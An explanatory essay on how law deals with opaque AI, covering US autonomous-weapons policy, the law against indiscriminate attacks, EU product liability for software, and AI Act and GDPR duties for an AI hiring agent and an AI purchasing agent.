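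The US Department of Defense limits autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect ships from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

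The directive also requires realistic testing, and further testing if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and get clear information about its status. The directive does more to show what a weapon is doing than why, because none of these rules requires anyone to explain how a neural network recognises a target. The directive is also internal policy that the department's leaders can rewrite, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

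### Can an unexplained weapon distinguish between targets?

International law forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that soldiers can't direct at a specific military target. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether an AI process that nobody can explain can meet this standard. Good test results may not be enough, because the system might reach the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later lead to disaster.

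Boothby expects governments to treat trust in military AI as a matter of degree, and suggests requiring more trust for some uses than for others. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten. He accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that we can understand and learn from those mistakes, which may be impossible with AI. He also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system perform badly. Such a list would be very hard to write for an opaque system.

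He mostly raises questions without answering them. The rule against indiscriminate attacks concerns what a weapon can do, so an opaque weapon could in principle satisfy it through good test results alone. But those results apply only to conditions like the ones tested. A weapon that has learned to recognise tanks partly by the sand around them may pass every test in a desert and then attack lorries parked on a beach. A lawyer's approval of such a weapon is worth much more if it limits where soldiers may use it.

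On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The text could include something like the duty of explicability that Article 36 wants, but governments have so far agreed only to draft it.

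### Liability

Someone who claims compensation for a defective product normally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Suppose an app uses a neural network to set insulin doses, and a patient is hospitalized after a wrong dose. She may be unable to show whether the network made a mistake or her glucose sensor gave a false reading.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes this easier for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product. If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form if this is proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the app was defective. If the manufacturer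 discloses it but technical complexity still makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the patient needs to show only that the defect or link is *likely*. The court then presumes it, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

EU law has dealt with opaque systems in a similar way before. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, employees could not understand how their employer set their pay. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that it was not discriminating.

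Under the directive, a manufacturer also isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". It isn't enough that the company itself didn't know about the defect. The maker of a neural network might argue that no existing method could have found the flaw, but ordinary testing finds many flaws that nobody can explain. How courts treat this argument will largely determine whether manufacturers or patients pay for errors that are hard to foresee. The directive lets member states restrict this defence in some circumstances.

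The power to order disclosure can reduce opacity for the patient and the court, but the rest of the directive mainly moves the cost of opacity to the manufacturer. This may encourage companies to build systems they can examine, but only if doing so costs less than paying claims. If a company expects ten claims of €200,000 each, it has no financial reason to spend €5 million to make its network easier to understand.

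### A hiring agent and a purchasing agent

EU rules can treat two agents very differently even when both are built on the same opaque language model and nobody reviews their decisions. Suppose a Dutch furniture retailer buys two such agents. One interviews 1,000 applicants for warehouse jobs by chat, rejects 960 and hires the rest. The other chooses suppliers and orders stock.

| Rule | Hiring agent | Purchasing agent |
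|---|---|---|
| People must know they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Applies | Applies if it deals directly with people at suppliers |
| Limits on fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Apply | Usually do not apply |
| Explanation of individual decisions | GDPR now, perhaps Article 86 later | Usually not required |
| Logs, instructions and supervision (AI Act, Articles 12 to 14) | From December 2027, unless exempt | Not required |
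| Product Liability Directive | Does not cover a lost job | Does not cover the retailer's losses |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* include AI agents among the systems that must be designed to inform people that they are interacting with AI. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. They help applicants judged by an agent know that they are dealing with AI, but not how the agent judges them.

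Under the GDPR, the retailer probably can't let the hiring agent reject applicants on its own unless an exception applies. Even then, applicants can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Adding a manager who reads a summary and clicks "reject" 960 times may appear to solve the legal problem without catching many more errors.

A rejected applicant can already ask how the hiring agent used her data, but someone who never saw the job advertisement has no decision to ask about. If the agent also chooses who sees the advertisement, it could exclude older people without anyone complaining. Discrimination law forbids this, but it can't be enforced until somebody discovers the exclusion. The AI Act could help considerably, because it lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. But most of the relevant documents won't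 be compulsory until December 2027, or later if the agent is exempt because it was already on the market.

Far fewer rules apply to the purchasing agent. Suppose it orders 4,000 lamps instead of 400, at €25 each. The retailer may well have to pay the extra €90,000, because it authorised the agent to place orders. Under the Product Liability Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for injury and certain damage to property or data, so the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the agent's provider to recover the money. A private individual whose shopping agent made the same mistake could not claim under the directive either, because it doesn't cover money lost on an unwanted purchase.

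The field of use largely determines which systems are high-risk, and autonomy affects only how much supervision a high-risk system needs. Annex III does not list purchasing, and the 2026 amendments added no new high-risk uses, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. Article 12 may therefore not require logs for an agent that can spend millions of euros unattended, although it does require them for a program that only ranks CVs for a manager. The amendments do mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the technologies an inspection body is competent to assess.

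It makes some sense to regulate by field, because lawmakers can list fields in advance and losing a job opportunity usually harms a person more than surplus lamps harm a shop. But an agent's work can move from one field to another. If the retailer later lets its purchasing agent choose self-employed carpenters and set their terms, the agent could become high-risk, because the employment category in Annex III covers self-employed work. The retailer might not notice that it had taken on new legal duties.

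Even for the hiring agent, Articles 12 to 14 don't require anyone to understand how the language model reaches its decisions, and they don't limit how long the agent may work between human checks. The retailer can demand tamper-proof logs, test results and a spending limit in its contracts with the provider, which may be its only way to get them for the purchasing agent.
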